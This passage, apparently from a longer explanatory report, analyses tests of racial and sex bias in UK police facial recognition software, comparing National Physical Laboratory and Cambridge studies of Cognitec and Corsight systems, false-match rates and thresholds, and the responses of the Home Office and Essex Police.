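The software also did worse for volunteers under 21, finding them on 84% of walks and older volunteers on 90%. The difference was statistically significant, but most of the youngest volunteers were police cadets who all came on the busiest day. On that day the software found people under 170 cm tall on 77% of walks and taller people on 91%, probably because others in the crowd hid shorter people from the cameras. The age gap may therefore come largely from height and crowding.

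### The national database

Police also use facial recognition after a crime, for example to compare a face from a security camera with photographs of people they have arrested. In 2023, Mansfield rated the NEC software equitable for this purpose because the right person came first in every search. That result doesn't show what happens when the right person isn't in the database.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used photographs of 401 people from the 2022 volunteer group to test the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database. When the person was in the database, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The researchers then ran 3,914 searches for people who weren't in the database and counted how often the software returned someone anyway.

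| Group | False-match rate at threshold 0.8 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.04 points |
| Asian | 4.0% | 1.1 points |
| Black | 5.5% | 1.5 points |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.3 points |
| Black women | 9.9% | 2.6 points |

The difference between White people and the other two groups is too large to be due to chance (P < 0.001). The ratio between their rates is much less certain. The White rate equals its standard error, which happens when all the false matches come from one person, so calling the Asian rate "100 times" the White rate would be too precise. The gap in percentage points is more reliable. The Asian rate is about 4 points higher than the White rate, with an interval from 1.8 to 6.1.

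Looking only at ethnicity would have hidden the difference between Black men and Black women. Black men had a lower false match rate than Asian people, and nearly all of the Black group's false matches came from searches for women.

At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false matches, but a gap in correct identifications appeared. The software found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for White people and 87% for Black people, and all three differences were significant. An auditor who looked only at false matches would recommend 0.9 without noticing this gap.

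In this kind of search, a false match puts people at risk if their photographs are already in the database. *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* (Wilding and Booth) describes a man police arrested for a burglary in a city he had never visited, after face-searching software confused him with another person of South Asian heritage.

Who faces this risk also depends on whom the police search for, because wrong candidates usually resemble the person in the search photograph. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would appear as the top wrong candidate at a threshold of 0.7. With equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of these candidates and White men 4%. If searches followed the mix of people arrested, the shares would be 9% for Black women and 29% for White men. The laboratory concluded that the mix of searches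 can have a larger effect than the software's bias.

### The official response

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, accepts in its *Summary* (2025) that at the setting police use, the software is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". Police run about 25,000 searches a month on the database of around 19 million photographs. The ministry stresses that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every possible match. The laboratory didn't test how well people catch the software's mistakes, so its results can't show how much protection these checks give.

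The ministry bought a replacement from another company and planned to test it in operation in early 2026. In the meantime, police reissued their training and guidance. The ministry also asked the police inspectorate to examine the safeguards, with help from the Forensic Science Regulator. The ministry expected that inspection to begin by the end of March 2026.

Elected police and crime commissioners said that police had used the technology without adequate safeguards, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, demanded "urgent clarity", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the database still used the tested version, 5.5, although Cognitec had reached 5.9, and that the company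 says its upgrades have greatly reduced bias.

A Home Office spokesman told The Telegraph that the replacement has "no statistically significant bias". The ministry was more careful in its own summary, which says that there are settings with no significant variation between groups. Neither statement includes how large a gap the test could have missed.

### Two verdicts on the software in Essex

Essex Police uses live facial recognition software from another company, Corsight, at a threshold of 55 out of 100. Two groups of researchers tested it and seemed to reach opposite conclusions about whether it identifies Black people more often than White people.

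A University of Cambridge team sent 188 actors past police vans in Chelmsford in February 2025. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), the police force's own account of its duties under equality law, reports that the facial recognition software correctly identified Black people more often than White people. The difference was about 10 percentage points and statistically significant.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) instead reused the 2022 video from London and Cardiff. It found a smaller difference in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

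| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 188 | 401 |
| Conditions | Live deployment in Chelmsford | Recorded video from five deployments |
| Overall identification rate at threshold 55 | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Identification rate for Black people compared with White people | About 10 points higher | 3.2 points higher (−1.0 to 7.4) |
| People falsely matched | 6, of whom 4 were Black | 3 at threshold 55, of whom 2 were Black |

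The Cambridge identification rate comes from Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The two rates differ so much that the studies can't have been equally hard for the software. Even in the laboratory's data, the rate ranged from 84% on one day to 93% on another.

This difference in difficulty may explain much of the disagreement. When software identifies nearly everyone, the rates for two groups can't differ by much. In the laboratory, the software identified 90.8% of Black people and 87.6% of White people, so the odds of being identified were about 1.4 times as high for Black people. If the Cambridge rates were about 58% and 48%, which would fit the published average and gap, the odds would be about 1.5 times as high, nearly the same as in the laboratory.

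The National Physical Laboratory calculated an identification rate for each person and compared the averages, so it didn't treat ten walks by one person as ten independent cases. Its standard error for the overall rate was 0.9 points; it would have been 0.5 if all the walks had been independent. That is a design effect of about 3.4, so roughly 4,000 walks gave about as much information as 1,200 independent ones.

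The same effect could decide whether the Cambridge result is convincing. Suppose a quarter of the 188 actors were Black and each actor walked past ten times. If an analyst treated every walk as independent, a 10-point gap would be 3.8 standard errors from zero. With a design effect of 3.4, it would be about 2.0 standard errors from zero, which is barely significant. Chance could then also easily explain the difference between the two studies' gaps of 10 and 3 points, so calling one significant and the other not significant would obscure how similar they are.

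The laboratory's data also contain a larger gap that its overall tests didn't flag. The software identified Black men on 94.3% of walks and White men on 86.5%, a gap of 7.8 points with a standard error of 2.5 and a P value of about 0.002. These were the highest and lowest rates among six groups, so an analyst should correct for the 15 possible pairs. The corrected P value is still below 0.05. The laboratory's test of all six groups gave a P value of 0.15, partly because it also included groups with similar rates.

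However, the gap between Black and White men may not come entirely from the software. More Black volunteers attended on 28 July than on any other date, and the software did best that day. Comparing people who walked past on the same day would help separate the effect of the date from that of the software.

Whether a higher identification rate is an advantage depends on why someone is on the list. The system fails a missing person at risk of harm when it doesn't find them, but a suspect who is more likely to be identified faces a greater chance of arrest than other suspects. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth that an offender walking past the Essex cameras was more likely to be identified if they were Black, and that this warranted further investigation.

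### False matches in Essex

Four of the six people falsely matched in the Cambridge study were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. If ethnicity made no difference, at least four of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. The Cambridge report called the imbalance "unlikely to be due to chance alone", according to Wilding and Booth. Six people are too few to estimate the size of the difference, but earlier tests of other software also found false matches concentrated among Black people, which makes the result more believable.

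The laboratory's results at threshold 55 can neither confirm nor contradict this. The software produced seven false alerts, and the published averages imply that five came from one Black woman. The other two came from a Black man and an Asian man. With only three people falsely matched, there is a 17% chance that none would be White even if ethnicity made no difference.

At threshold 50 the software falsely matched ten people, and the differences between groups became significant. With a watchlist of 180,000, the false-match rate was 1.7% for Black people, 0.2% for Asian people and zero for White people.

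The laboratory's 2026 rule for judging these results is better than the 2023 version. It requires any significant difference to be inconsequential for the people affected, and it cites police guidance suggesting a false-match rate below 1 in 1,000. At threshold 50, the software fails with 18,000 people on the watchlist, where the estimated rate for Black women is about 1 in 375, but passes with 1,800, where the rate is about 1 in 3,700.

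A difference that isn't statistically significant still passes automatically. At threshold 55 and a watchlist of 18,000, the estimated rate for Black women is about 1 in 1,200. That estimate comes from a single person, so the test can't show that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. The risk in Essex is smaller because the force's watchlists average about 2,000 people, which would bring the estimate to about 1 in 11,000.

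The test used good photographs taken on the same day as the video and produced no false alerts with scores above 61. In August 2025 the force had a false alert with a score of 75, when the software compared a passer-by with a side-on photograph of a missing child. Two other false alerts that month, and one in October 2024, involved lower scores or poor images. A varied test with the kinds of photographs police use would have been more likely to reveal this problem.

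Reusing the same volunteers allows a fair comparison between different software, because the faces and conditions are the same for each system. But it also means that every new test includes the same 60 Black women. If a few of them happen to be unusually easy to confuse with others, they could affect the results each time, so agreement between these tests is weaker evidence than agreement between tests on different people.

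### What the force did

Essex Police stopped using the cameras on 26 August 2025. Its documents give two reasons for the pause. Jennings says it followed the three false alerts that month, but also lists it among the responses to the Cambridge study. Essex Police's public explanation, *Live Facial Recognition*, mentions only the study.

The force asked Corsight to reduce the difference in identification rates, and the company says it has. The force also consulted a local data ethics committee. According to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), the committee advised the force not to ignore either study and suggested bringing the two research teams together to explain why their results differed. This was good advice, since the teams could have compared results for the same groups and analysed repeated walks in the same way.

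The studies also led to different advice about the threshold. The Cambridge team thought the force could safely lower it, while the laboratory found significant differences in false matches at 50. Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, advised against going below 50 unless there was an exceptional need to identify as many people as possible, and against going above 55 because the software would miss more suspects. He said lowering the threshold to 51 would raise the identification rate by 1.7 points and false alarms by 0.23 points, which might not be worthwhile.

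That figure for false alerts appears to come from the test with 180,000 people on the watchlist. With 2,000 on the list, the increase would be about 90 times smaller, or about one extra false alert for every 39,000 people. This would make a lower threshold more attractive, although Black people would probably receive more than their share of the extra false alerts.

The force kept the threshold at 55 and resumed deployments in April 2026. By late July, it had scanned about 353,000 faces without a false match, according to company figures in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. By the rule of three, the false-match rate in those conditions is probably below 1 in 118,000. Because there were no false matches, the figures don't show which group would have more of them.

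Essex Police says, inaccurately, that neither study found evidence that the software disproportionately misidentifies people. The Cambridge team thought the imbalance it found was unlikely to be due to chance alone, and the laboratory found a significant imbalance at threshold 50. The force could fairly have said that false matches were rare in both studies and that the laboratory found no significant imbalance at threshold 55.

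The force also says its records show no disparity after an alert, and it now reviews alerts and their outcomes every quarter by age, sex and ethnicity. These records can show whether officers treat people differently after an alert, but not whether the software finds Black suspects more often than White suspects, because nobody records the people on the watchlist who walk past unnoticed. Measuring that would take another test of the updated software with volunteers, preferably new ones.
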